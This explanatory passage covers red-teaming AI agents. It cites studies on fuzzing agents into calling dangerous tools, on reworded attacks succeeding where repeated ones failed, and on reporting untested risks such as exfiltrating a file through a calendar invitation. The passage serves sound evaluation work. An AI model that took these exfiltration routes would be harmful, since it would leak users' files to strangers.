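A team may find nothing because the system is safe or because its attacks were poor. When Wu and colleagues sent their fuzzer's first-draft requests to agents, the agents used the intended tools in the intended order only 27% of the time. In the other runs, the attack would never have reached the dangerous tool, often because a file was missing or a parameter was wrongly named. A tester who saw only the final result could have mistaken these failures for evidence that the system was secure.

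The researchers also took 100 vulnerabilities they had already confirmed and attacked each one five times without rewording the attack. Only 91 of the 500 attempts succeeded, even though the flaw was there every time. When they reworded the attacks, 443 out of 500 succeeded. The one agent of the 20 in which the fuzzer found nothing therefore isn't necessarily safe.

Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Testers can find an input that makes the system fail, but they can't try every input that might. Even if an attack fails many times in a row, that only limits its plausible success rate under the conditions tested.

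Evidence about a system's structure can support a stronger claim. If the mail server accepts only colleagues' addresses, the assistant can't use it to email a file to a stranger, whatever the model writes. That conclusion depends on the server working properly, and it doesn't rule out other ways the file could reach a stranger. Casper and colleagues hope that understanding a model's internal calculations will eventually provide similar evidence about the model itself, but when they wrote, nobody had made such analysis work thoroughly on large models.

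A test that finds no vulnerabilities is still useful if readers can tell what the team tried. Feffer and colleagues want reports to name the significant risks that a team knowingly left untested. Without that list, "no successful attacks on the email assistant" could mean that the team tried 3,000 times to make it forward a file but never tried to make it put the file's contents in a calendar invitation.
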